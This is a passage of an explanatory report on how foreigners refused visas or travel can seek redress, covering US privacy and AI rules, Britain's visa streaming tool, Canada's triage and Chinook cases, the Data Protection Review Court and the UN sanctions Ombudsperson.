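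Ibrahim sued in 2006. A federal appeals court held in 2012 that she could invoke the Constitution from Malaysia because her years at Stanford had given her a substantial connection to the United States. After a trial, Judge William Alsup ordered the government in 2014 to correct its records, more than nine years after the agent's mistake. Consular officers had meanwhile refused her a new visa on other grounds, and Alsup did not order them to issue one. Benítez has no comparable connection, and the Supreme Court's 2020 statement casts doubt on whether Ibrahim's constitutional argument would still succeed.

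### The Privacy Act and the Judicial Redress Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 lets people see and correct the records federal agencies hold about them, and sue if an agency refuses. Only US citizens and permanent residents have these rights. From 2007 Homeland Security voluntarily let other foreigners use parts of the procedure, but an executive order of January 2017 told agencies to exclude them as far as the law allowed. Benítez can still request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which is open to anyone, but agencies may withhold details of law enforcement methods, and visa records are confidential.

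The Judicial Redress Act, which took effect in 2016, extends some Privacy Act claims to citizens of countries that the attorney general designates. These are mainly EU members, so the cousin could qualify but Benítez could not. The Act covers records that a public authority or a company in a designated country transferred to certain US agencies to fight crime. Booking data that a Spanish airline sent to CBP might qualify. An ESTA form probably would not, because the traveller sends it herself and for a different purpose.

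A qualifying person can sue over a refusal to disclose or correct a record, or over an intentional unlawful disclosure. Congress left out the Privacy Act claim that best fits a refused traveller, which lets a US citizen sue when an inaccurate record leads to an adverse decision. Agencies can also use the exemptions that let them withhold law enforcement records. A Spaniard might therefore get a court to order a booking record corrected but get no ruling on the refusal it caused.

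A 2012 agreement between the EU and the United States on airline passenger data forbids significant adverse decisions based solely on automated processing of the data, much as Article 22 of the GDPR does. It also provides that people of any nationality may seek redress under US law, and names DHS TRIP as the administrative route. But the agreement states that it creates no rights under US law, so a refused traveller could not sue to enforce it and would have to ask European officials to raise the breach. A separate body, the Data Protection Review Court, handles complaints about American intelligence agencies.

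### The White House's rules on AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, train the staff who oversee them and, "when appropriate", give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and were supposed to stop using systems that fell short.

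The memorandum refers to individuals without requiring them to be citizens, so if an AI tool were a principal basis for revoking Benítez's visa, the State Department would apparently owe her a human review. "A principal basis" is also easier to meet than the GDPR's "solely", since a tool can be the main reason for a decision that an official signed.

Several limits weaken this appeal in practice. The memorandum excludes AI in national security systems, and a senior official in each agency can waive some requirements. An agency may rely on an existing procedure, so Homeland Security could point to DHS TRIP, and the State Department might argue that a revoked visa holder can apply again. If a program only suggested names, as Canary Mission did, the department could also say that the analyst's report was the principal basis for its decision. Courts do not normally let private people enforce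 White House instructions to agencies, so Benítez would depend on the department to apply the rule to itself.

### The case for speed and secrecy

The government says it must be able to act quickly. An officer who learns that a visa holder may be planning an attack cannot wait for a hearing while that person boards a plane. Someone who is still abroad also loses less than a resident facing deportation, who may lose a home and a job. These are good reasons to revoke a visa before any review, but they do not justify refusing review a month later, when officials have had time to check whether they had the right person.

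One justification for DHS TRIP's uniform letter is that it prevents a terrorist group from using the complaint form to find out which of its members could travel unnoticed. If DHS TRIP told every innocent applicant that she was not on the watchlist, anyone who received a vaguer letter could infer that she was. But the uniform letter also leaves innocent people uncertain about whether they are on it.

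That argument applies to watchlists more than to other grounds. Even for watchlists, the government tells citizens who have been denied boarding whether they are on the No Fly List, so it accepts some disclosure where the person has enforceable rights. Showing a visa holder the public post that led to her revocation would reveal little beyond the fact that someone had read it. When officials publicised the Kirk revocations, they quoted the posts. They could send the same quotation to the person concerned and let her reply, for instance that the account belonged to someone else.

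## British and Canadian visa-sorting tools

American plaintiffs have had to use cables and officials' testimony to work out how the government chose whom to turn away. In Britain, two campaign groups sued over a visa-sorting program itself and learned part of how it worked.

### The streaming tool

In 2015 the UK Home Office began using a program called the streaming tool to rate visa applications green, amber or red. The rating determined how closely officers examined an application. They spent more time on red applications and had to justify approving them to a more senior colleague. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), officers approved about 99.5 percent of green applications and 48.59 percent of red ones.

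The Home Office kept a list of nationalities it considered suspect, and the tool rated everyone who held one of them red. For other applicants, nationality was one factor among several. The Home Office admitted that the tool used nationality but never disclosed how much weight each factor had, so the Bolivian cook, who needs a visa for London as well as Madrid, could not have predicted her rating.

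The Home Office put nationalities on the list if it associated them with many "adverse events", which included overstaying, working without permission and visa refusals. Applicants of a listed nationality got red ratings. Officers refused about half of all red applications, and each refusal counted as another reason to keep the nationality on the list.

In a hypothetical example, a nationality stays on the list as long as it has more than 50 adverse events per 1,000 applicants, and its overstays fall from 60 per 1,000 to 10. If its applicants are rated red, officers refuse about 500 of every 1,000. Adding the 10 overstays gives 510 adverse events, so the nationality stays listed. If the applicants were rated green, officers would refuse about 5, and the total of 15 would take the nationality off the list.

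### A challenge that ended without a judgment

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in the High Court in June 2020. Foxglove, a non-profit that brings cases about technology, represented JCWI. English courts let a group seek judicial review if it has a "sufficient interest" in the matter, so JCWI did not have to find an applicant who could prove that she had been rated red.

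British equality law generally forbids discrimination by nationality, but ministers may authorise officials to examine applications from certain nationalities more rigorously. The Home Office relied on such an authorisation, and JCWI argued that the tool exceeded it by influencing the decisions themselves. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), JCWI also argued that the tool discriminated by race, that the feedback from refusals made it irrational, and that the tool encouraged officials to look for evidence confirming the rating.

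As with the Dutch visa profiles, the gap in approval rates proves little, since an accurate tool would produce one too. The rule about senior colleagues is better evidence because it made approving a red application more work than refusing it. A similar imbalance weakened reviewers' checks in the experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues. A 2017 report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, an official watchdog, had already described the tool as a de facto decision-maker. The Home Office could reply that officers approved nearly half the red applications, so they were not treating the colour as final.

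No judge considered these arguments. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool until it was redesigned, and that officials would not take nationality into account in the meantime. The change took effect on 7 August. The Home Office did not accept the allegations, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). JCWI's legal policy director said the decision "effectively concedes the claim", in a statement quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service. The groups had asked the court to halt the tool and declare it unlawful. The halt gave them most of what they wanted, and the case ended.

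The streaming tool case ended without a declaration that could have helped others, and it established no rule about profiles that are updated using the refusals they help produce. Later claimants can, however, cite a separate case, decided on 11 August 2020, in which the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not properly checked the software for bias by race or sex.

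It also did little for people the Home Office had already refused, because the undertaking covered only future applications. A cook refused in 2019 would have had to apply and pay again, and declare the earlier refusal. Visitors generally have no right of appeal in Britain, and the time limit for judicial review is three months at most. A judgment against the tool might have supported a late claim, but she could rely only on a letter addressed to somebody else.

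### Britain's current tools

The Home Office promised to finish the redesign by 30 October 2020 and planned equality and data protection assessments, according to Computer Weekly (2020). It later introduced the Complexity Application Routing Solution, which sorts visa applications by how complex they appear to be.

Benítez does not need a visa for a short visit to Britain, but since January 2025 she has needed an Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA), the British counterpart of ETIAS. If the Home Office refuses it, she cannot appeal and has to apply for a visa instead.

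Other British tools deal with people already in the country. One flags planned marriages for officials to investigate as possible shams. Another, called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which cases enforcement staff should act on. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International showed that officials must explain in writing when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The streaming tool created the same imbalance for red applications.

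### The British replacement for Article 22

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the Article 22 that Britain had inherited from the EU with new Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The EU version prohibits significant decisions without human involvement by default, while the British version generally permits them if the authority tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, still require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

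Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". When judging this, the authority must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling. The safeguards would probably not have covered refusals made with the streaming tool, because officers gave red applications the most attention. The decisions with the least human involvement were probably the green approvals, which no applicant would want to contest.

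A refused applicant could answer that an officer who only looks for reasons to confirm a red rating is not meaningfully involved, and the wording on profiling gives this view some support. However, ministers can define meaningful human involvement by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval. A government that lost this argument in court could therefore change the definition for later cases.

The new articles could help Benítez more with an ETA. If software alone refused her, she could demand that an official review the refusal, even though she could not appeal. The rules do not apply to decisions made before they came into force, and the data protection regulator opened a consultation on its guidance only on 31 March 2026, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

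Another provision lets the Home Office withhold personal data if disclosing it would prejudice immigration control. Two campaign groups, Open Rights Group and the3million, persuaded the courts in 2021 and again in 2023 that this exemption lacked adequate safeguards, and the government had to rewrite it. Here too, organisations won a rule change that a single refused applicant would have struggled to get.

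### Canada's triage of visitor visas

Benítez would need a visa to visit Canada. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using data analytics on visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018. In January 2022 it extended the system to all applications from abroad, according to its announcement that month.

Canada's system for sorting temporary resident visa applications first looks for simple ones, such as those from people Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. It can find that such an applicant is eligible, and an officer then checks for security risks and criminal records and makes the final decision. The system sorts the remaining files by complexity and assigns them to officers, who assess them in full. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system speeds up the eligibility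 assessment of simple files by 87 percent and never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

This is better for applicants than a tool that marks people as suspect, but it still divides them into two groups, and the overall approval rate does not show the difference between them. Officers approved 50 percent of visitor visa applications in 2024, according to IRCC's *Summary Data Sheet* (2025). Suppose, for illustration, that the system found 30 of every 100 applicants eligible and that all of them got visas. The other 70 would share 20 visas, an approval rate of about 29 percent. That would not prove unfairness, since simple files are often strong ones. But a rule that favours people with earlier approvals also prolongs the effects of old mistakes, because someone wrongly refused five years ago lacks the approval that would have put her on the quick route.

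To check the system's accuracy, IRCC has officers fully review some of the applications that the system found eligible. This can reveal approvals that were too generous, but not whether the rules passed over equally good applicants, because the reviews cover only people the system selected.

### Chinook and the search for fraud patterns

Officers also use Chinook, a program based on Microsoft Excel that displays applicants' details from IRCC's case files in columns. It offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations.

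Lawyers object that Chinook encourages officers to decide too quickly. *Unreasonable Immigration Refusals on the Rise in Canada* (Creates and Trecroce, 2025) cites parliamentary committee figures for 2021. Officers used Chinook for 20 percent of visitor visa decisions and refused 42 percent of those applicants, compared with an average of 26 percent. If that average includes the Chinook files, the refusal rate without Chinook was about 22 percent. For study permits, the same calculation gives 51 percent with Chinook and about 38 percent without. But officers may have used Chinook mainly for batches of weaker applications, so these figures do not show that the program caused the refusals.

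A third program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, resembles the ETIAS screening rules more closely. It searches incoming applications for patterns found in past problem cases, such as those in which officials discovered false statements. A risk assessment officer sees the result and decides whether to investigate, and the findings go to the officer handling the application. Risk indicators approved through this process can also appear in Chinook. If a pattern wrongly linked Benítez's job and city to fraud, it could lead to an investigation and affect the handling officer's view of her file, even if the program did not recommend a refusal.

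### The published impact assessments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess automated systems that make administrative decisions or recommend them to officials. The department answers a questionnaire about the system's likely effects, and the answers determine its impact level, from 1 to 4. Systems at higher levels face stricter requirements, including for expert review and human involvement. The department must publish the results of the assessment.

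IRCC had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to *Q-1772* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question. It rated its visitor visa triage system at level 2 and published that assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before announcing the system's extension to all countries. By then it had used the system on Chinese and Indian applicants for several years.

Benítez can read these assessments from Asunción, but she will not be able to read the EU's register of migration systems. The assessments describe what a system does and what risks the department has identified, but not what happened to her own file. The directive is an internal government policy, so a breach does not by itself give her a right to a visa or a new decision.

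Its scope also leaves gaps. IRCC explains in *Uses of technology across the department* that tools which neither make nor recommend a decision need no assessment. IRCC nevertheless lists an assessment in progress for a spreadsheet aid whose description fits Chinook. A program can influence a decision without recommending anything, for instance by determining which facts an officer sees first.

### Asking the Federal Court for leave

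A foreigner refused a Canadian visa can go to the Federal Court in her own name from anywhere in the world. She first needs the court's permission, called leave, and has 60 days to ask for it if the decision was made abroad. A judge normally decides from written documents whether she has an arguable case. The court fee is 50 Canadian dollars. Lawyers typically charge between 2,500 and 4,000 dollars for this stage and a further 4,000 to 8,000 for a hearing, according to *Federal Court Immigration Caseload Quadruples Since 2020* on the blog RefDesk. Someone refused a visa for a short holiday would probably just apply again.

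A person refused a Canadian visa can get more information than refused applicants in many other countries. Since 2022, foreigners abroad have been able to request their own files under Canada's Privacy Act, and in July 2025 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began sending the officer's notes with many refusal letters. The notes may mention Chinook, and the case file should record any risk indicator.

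Few cases reach a hearing. Judges granted leave in roughly 9 to 12 percent of immigration and refugee filings in both 2020 and 2025, according to the immigration advice site Moving2Canada (2026). The leave rate does not measure how many of these applicants then won, but if half did, about 5 in every 100 people who filed would have won in court. Others get a second decision without a ruling, because IRCC sometimes agrees to reconsider a weak refusal instead of defending it.

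Immigration cases at Canada's Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025. Chief Justice Alan Diner said the court still had 44 judges, as The Canadian Press reported in *Federal Court staff work weekends, on vacation to keep up with cases* (2026). The court had 28,000 immigration cases pending in mid-2026. Creates and Trecroce report that a case that once took six to eight months took 14 to 18 by 2024, too long for a student whose course starts in September.

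Some lawyers blame hasty, software-assisted refusals for the surge in filings. Moving2Canada points out that the share of cases granted leave has barely changed, so the surge does not prove that decisions have become worse. If that share stayed at 10 percent, though, arguable cases would have risen from about 640 to 2,800 a year. IRCC also received many more applications, which could explain much of this increase.

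### Does the software matter to a judge?

Since 2019 the Supreme Court of Canada has required officials' decisions to be justified, transparent and intelligible. Visa applicants have tried to use this standard to challenge Chinook.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man argued that IRCC had relied on AI in refusing him a work permit. Justice Brown agreed that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", in a passage reproduced by BC Injury Law. He considered this irrelevant because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to review whether it was fair and reasonable. He wrote that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

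IRCC denies that Chinook contains any AI, so its description of the program differs from the judge's. His reasoning did not depend on which description was right. That reasoning holds if the officer's reasons answer the applicant's evidence, because using a spreadsheet does not make a sound refusal worse. It holds less well for fairness, which is largely a matter of process. If the spreadsheet omitted the letter from Benítez's employer, an officer could write plausible reasons without opening the letter.

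Later judges accepted that such a case was possible but required proof. In *Raja* (2023), Justice Ahmed rejected a complaint about Chinook because the applicant had no evidence that it had made the officer overlook anything important. In *Safarian* (2023), Justice Grammond set aside a study permit refusal whose stock phrases appeared to come from Chinook, but he did so because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi* (2023), he wrote that a refusal might be unreasonable if the tool showed the officer only part of the application. Karas and Asadi (2026) conclude in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that applicants must connect the software to a specific error.

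The fullest examination is in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production business until the pandemic halted it, got a place on a management degree in Canada and said she wanted the skills to run such a business again. The officer refused her a study permit, finding no logical progression in her plans and doubting that she would go home. Although her husband was staying in Iran, the officer thought her ties there were weak because she was taking her son with her. Justice Battista found that these reasons did not answer her evidence. He set aside her refusal and her son's, and ordered a different officer to decide again.

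The judge rejected her arguments about Chinook. She said Chinook left officers too little time to read the evidence, and asked him to stop presuming that they had read it. He called her estimate of the officer's time untested and kept the presumption. He said an applicant can show that an officer ignored evidence by pointing out that the reasons don't mention it.

Mehrara also wanted the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet. Her lawyers skipped the usual step of asking the court to order IRCC to produce them, which they thought pointless because IRCC did not keep the Chinook material. Battista held that he did not need the material, since the error was visible in the reasons and Mehrara's file showed no risk indicator. The officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were. Battista warned, however, that deleting all such material every day might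 not be best practice, especially when an indicator was present.

An applicant must show how the software affected her refusal, but the department deletes the records that would show it. Battista's approach protects her if the officer gave poor reasons, but it would do less for Benítez if a risk indicator made an officer suspicious and he then wrote a careful refusal based on her modest savings. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how governments use software and recommends access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

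Canadian courts also hold that officers owe temporary applicants only a low degree of procedural fairness, which weakens these applicants' challenges. *The Federal Court’s dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026) reports that the court applied this standard again in *Kamyab* in 2026, when it rejected an entrepreneur's complaint about "mass refusal".

### Suing for everyone or for oneself

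JCWI's challenge affected every visa application after 7 August 2020. Mehrara's challenge affected two applications, and IRCC could go on using Chinook. But Mehrara and her son got new decisions, whereas JCWI's case brought none for people the Home Office had refused after a red rating.

Part of the reason is that the people suing wanted different things. JCWI wanted the tool gone and could accept the Home Office's offer without consulting the applicants the tool had already harmed, who were not parties to the case. An applicant who wants to study or see her family has no reason to keep challenging a spreadsheet once a judge has found another fault in the refusal. If IRCC offers early on to reconsider her application, she will usually accept, and her case will end without a ruling on the software.

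The two approaches are compatible. Canadian courts can also let an organisation sue in the public interest, and the Canadian Council for Refugees has used this route to challenge the country's asylum agreement with the United States. A similar group could ask the Federal Court to review the deletion of Chinook records or the use of fraud patterns without needing a client whose refusal depended on either practice. If the court ordered IRCC to keep the records, later applicants could ask for the evidence that Mehrara's lawyers thought it pointless to request.

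## The Data Protection Review Court and the UN sanctions Ombudsperson

Canada's immigration department deleted the records that might have helped Fatemah Mehrara. In security cases the records usually survive, but the government will not show them to the person they are about. Two bodies deal with foreigners in that position. The Data Protection Review Court in Washington hears complaints about American electronic surveillance, and the UN sanctions Ombudsperson in New York examines requests for removal from a list of suspected terrorism supporters. Neither reviews automated visa decisions, but both matter to travellers like Benítez because governments set them up for foreigners who could not otherwise sue and whose files are secret.

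### Schrems II

Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who later founded noyb, complained to the Irish data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could collect it. EU law lets companies send personal data abroad freely if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately. The Court of Justice takes this to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The court struck down the Commission's first finding about the United States in 2015 and its replacement, the Privacy Shield, in July 2020, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

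In the second ruling, *Schrems II* (C-311/18), the judges found that American law did not limit surveillance to what was strictly necessary and gave people in Europe no rights they could enforce in court. The Privacy Shield let them complain to a State Department official, but this did not satisfy Article 47 of the Charter because the official belonged to the executive and could not give intelligence agencies binding orders.

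Ordinary American courts offered little alternative. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not sue because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. Few people can show this about a secret programme. The Judicial Redress Act lets some Europeans sue over their records, but intelligence agencies can exempt their files.

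### How a surveillance complaint works

In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which requires electronic surveillance to be necessary and proportionate and creates a two-stage complaints procedure. The attorney general then set up the Data Protection Review Court by regulation as the second stage. The Commission relied on both when it approved transfers for a third time in 2023, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*.

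The attorney general decides which countries qualify, and so far has chosen the EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Britain and Switzerland. The complaint must concern personal data that reached the United States from one of them. The order has no nationality requirement, so Benítez could perhaps complain about emails that her cousin's provider sent from Europe to America, if a European regulator accepted her case. She could not complain about the form she gave the embassy in Asunción, because that data came from Paraguay. The procedure covers only signals intelligence, such as intercepted messages, so she could not use it to challenge a consular officer who read her public posts.

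A complainant writes to the data protection regulator at home, which checks her identity and forwards the complaint. She does not have to prove that anyone watched her, whereas the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because they could not. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the director of national intelligence, investigates whether an agency broke the rules and can order a remedy, such as deleting unlawfully collected data. The complainant then has 60 days to ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the case. Three judges examine the secret file, and their decision binds the agencies.

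At each stage the complainant receives a standard reply that the review either found no violation or led to an order for a remedy. The reply neither confirms nor denies that an agency collected her data. The justification is the same as for the uniform letters of DHS TRIP. But a complainant who has won cannot tell that she has, and an agency's unlawful conduct remains hidden from her even after it has ended. At least every five years, the Commerce Department must ask the agencies whether they have declassified the information. If they have, the complainant may be able to request it.

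When the Commission reviewed the framework in 2024, a year after it took effect, the mechanism had received no complaints. The standard reply may partly explain this, since it gives people little reason to spend months on the procedure. Publishing yearly totals would help if many people complained. If 500 complained and 20 cases led to a remedy, no complainant could tell whether hers was among the 20. But if only one person complained, the total would reveal the outcome of her case.

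### Special advocates

The judges choose a special advocate for each case. Special advocates are lawyers with security clearance who read closed evidence and argue about it in the interests of the person affected. Britain introduced them in 1997 for the tribunal that hears appeals by foreigners whom the government wants to exclude or deport on national security grounds. In 1996, the European Court of Human Rights had found that an advisory panel was not an adequate safeguard in such cases.

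A British special advocate may talk freely to the appellant before reading the secret file, but afterwards normally needs the tribunal's permission to do so. She can point out that an informant contradicted himself. But if the file places the appellant at a meeting in Leeds on a certain Saturday, she may be unable to ask where he was that day. He could have photographs showing that he was at his sister's wedding and not know that they were relevant.

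In *A. and Others v the United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreigners detained as terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. Some of the men knew that the government accused them of raising money for terrorists, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was withheld from them. The court held that these men had not been able to challenge the allegations effectively.

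The advocate in the Data Protection Review Court has an even looser link to the complainant. Her job is to make sure that the judges hear the complainant's side and understand the issues, but she is not the complainant's lawyer. She can send the complainant written questions only after officials have checked that they reveal no secrets. This loose link does less harm than it would in a deportation case, because the complainant is not answering an accusation. The evidence on whether an agency searched too broadly or kept data too long is mostly in the agency's own records, which the advocate can read.

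### *Latombe* and the court's independence

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's 2023 decision, arguing that the review court depended on the American executive. The General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, rejected his case on 3 September 2025. It pointed to "several safeguards and conditions" in the executive order and the attorney general's regulation, according to Lewis Silkin's *Transatlantic trouble* (2025). PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case* reports that only the attorney general can dismiss the review court's judges, and only for cause. Neither the attorney general nor the intelligence agencies may improperly influence their work.

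The General Court also accepted that agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent body if judges can review the collection afterwards (Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*). It rejected Latombe's separate complaint about automated decisions, which concerned companies that receive European data, not border authorities.

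The Data Protection Review Court is a court only in a loose sense, since it sits within the Justice Department and Congress did not create it. The attorney general appoints its judges for renewable four-year terms. They may not be government employees, and the first eight included retired federal judges and a former attorney general, Eric Holder. noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers* objects that an executive order, not a statute, guarantees their independence. A president can rewrite an executive order without Congress's approval.

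The General Court answered that the Commission may amend or repeal its approval if American protections weaken. This gives the US government a reason not to interfere with the judges, because American companies want the data. It offers much less protection to a person whose complaint is pending when the order changes.

The timing of the assessment is a more serious weakness in the judgment. According to a post on the blog EU Law Analysis (2025), the General Court judged American law as it stood when the Commission adopted its decision in July 2023, under the previous administration, whereas the Court of Justice has previously taken later developments into account. The General Court could therefore ignore President Trump's removal of three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025, which left the board without a quorum. The board is supposed to review the complaints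 procedure each year.

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to set aside the judgment and annul the Commission's decision (case C-703/25 P; EUR-Lex, 2025). The United States is among the other parties. Appeals of this kind often take a year and a half or more.

The appeal could also fail on standing, because a private person who asks the EU courts to annul a general decision must normally show that it concerns them individually. The General Court skipped this question. Joe Jones, a privacy expert quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, expects the Court of Justice to rule on the substance too because the issue is important. Schrems avoided the standing problem by complaining to a regulator, which led an Irish court to refer the substantive question to the Court of Justice. He called Latombe's case "a rather narrow challenge" and said noyb was considering a broader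 one.

### The Kadi rulings

The UN Ombudsperson's office also grew out of a judgment in Luxembourg. Since 1999 a committee of all 15 Security Council members has kept a list of people and organisations that it links to al-Qaida and, later, Islamic State. Every country must freeze their money and refuse them entry. Governments propose the names, often based on intelligence, and in the early years a listed person could not ask anyone independent to check that intelligence.

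The UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets by regulation. Nobody showed him any evidence. A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision. The Court of Justice disagreed in September 2008, holding that EU measures must respect fundamental rights regardless of who requested them. It annulled the regulation as it applied to him and gave the EU three months to correct the procedure.

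The Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the committee's reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the EU list. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in July 2013. It held that at least one of the stated reasons must be specific and rest on a sufficiently solid factual basis, a test it later applied to visa refusals in *R.N.N.S.* If the authorities withhold evidence from the judges, the judges must decide without it.

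The first *Kadi* judgment meant that European governments might have to choose between obeying their own courts and obeying the Security Council. In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson by resolution 1904. The Ombudsperson reviewed Kadi's case, and the sanctions committee removed him from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

### Asking to leave the list

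The Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson, and the United Nations describes the role as independent and impartial. Any person or organisation on the al-Qaida and Islamic State list may apply to the Ombudsperson to be taken off it. They can apply from any country, without a fee or a lawyer.

The Ombudsperson spends four months, or up to six, collecting information from governments. A dialogue with the applicant follows, normally lasting two months. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to him, as far as the governments' secrecy rules allow, listens to his answers and usually tries to meet him. In one recent case a meeting was too dangerous, so the Ombudsperson interviewed a relative and a lawyer instead. The test is whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Someone who once supported al-Qaida can therefore succeed by showing that he has broken with it, and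 his answers in the dialogue may be the best evidence of that.

The Ombudsperson then reports to the committee and recommends whether to keep or remove the name. Before 2009 a single government could block a removal by withholding its consent. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the name on the list. A member can also send the question to the Security Council, where a permanent member could use its veto. The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian lawyer Kimberly Prost, served until 2015, and the committee never overturned any of her recommendations to remove a name.

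Lionel Dumont's petition, for example, reached the committee on 28 December 2023. The Ombudsperson presented the report on 23 December 2024, and the committee removed him from the sanctions list 60 days later, on 21 February 2025. He received formal notice, with a redacted copy of the report, on 19 March. An applicant whose petition the committee had refused in October 2024 also received a redacted report.

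By the end of March 2025, the Ombudsperson's office had accepted 112 petitions, according to Malanjum (2025), in *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur*. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, was then the Ombudsperson. The committee had decided 105 petitions after the full procedure and granted 72 of them, about 69 percent, removing 67 people and 28 organisations from the sanctions list. Another removal followed in June 2025, according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

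The success rate is a poor measure of the whole list's accuracy, because people with a good case are more likely to apply. It also excludes listed people who never hear of the office. Malanjum (2024) noted in *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* that no new petitions had arrived in the six months to September and suggested that listed people were often unaware of the procedure.

Governments can also ask the committee to remove people from the list. In October 2026 the committee removed three people at the request of the state that had proposed listing them, according to a UN press release reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026). Two of them were listed as regional leaders of the Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian group that was itself no longer listed.

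The list entry for one of these men, Bassam al-Hasri, gave two possible birth dates, three possible birthplaces and the alias Abu Ahmad al-Shami, which roughly means "Ahmad's father, from Damascus". Border software that compares travellers with such an entry could easily flag a stranger. Interpol circulates notices about people on the list, and ETIAS will check travellers against Interpol records. The stranger could not apply to the Ombudsperson, because he is not on the list, and would have to write to another UN office, the Focal Point for De-listing, which passes claims of mistaken identity to the committee.

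### Weak points of the Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson depends on what governments choose to share. The office has 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified information. In the two cases that finished between March and September 2024, seven states did not reply to its requests, and some governments that had proposed a name for the sanctions list sent only their opinion. Because there is no special advocate, the Ombudsperson has to investigate the case, keep the security services' secrets and serve as the applicant's only contact. An applicant may lose because of information that the Ombudsperson has read but is not allowed to mention to him.

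The job is also insecure. Malanjum worked on a consultant's contract that depended on approval of the UN budget. A shortage of money forced him to cancel an interview with an applicant and a character witness, and he had to ask the committee for two more months. He resigned in March 2025, effective in October. A paper in the Cyber Policy Portal database criticises the UN for giving the Ombudsperson the same contract terms as the experts who work for its sanctions committees, although the office's legitimacy depends on its independence from those committees. The Council has to renew the office's mandate periodically, and the current one runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

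In a 2012 report to the United Nations, Ben Emmerson, the special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, considered the office a real improvement but concluded that its procedure still fell short of due process. He recommended that the Ombudsperson's decision be final. The usual reply is that governments would share less intelligence with someone they could not overrule. The same concern arose when a state suggested publishing reports on successful applicants, and Malanjum answered that greater transparency should not make governments less willing to provide information.

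### How the two compare

| | Data Protection Review Court | UN Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The complainant never learns whether an agency collected her data or whether she won | The list and a summary of reasons are public; the applicant learns the result and receives a redacted report |
| Independence | Judges whom the attorney general appoints and can dismiss only for cause, under an executive order | One person whom the Secretary-General appoints, on a consultant's contract |
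| Closed evidence | Judges and a special advocate read the agencies' file | The Ombudsperson reads what governments agree to share |
| Power to change the result | Binding orders to the agencies | A recommendation that takes effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers it to the Security Council |

The Data Protection Review Court has stronger formal powers than the Ombudsperson, since it can compel an agency to delete data while the Ombudsperson can only make recommendations. But the Ombudsperson has produced dozens of results that anyone can verify, because removals from the sanctions list are public. A person removed from the list can open a bank account and cross a border. The Ombudsperson's results are easier to verify partly because a sanction must be public for banks and border guards to enforce it, whereas surveillance loses its purpose if its target knows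 about it.

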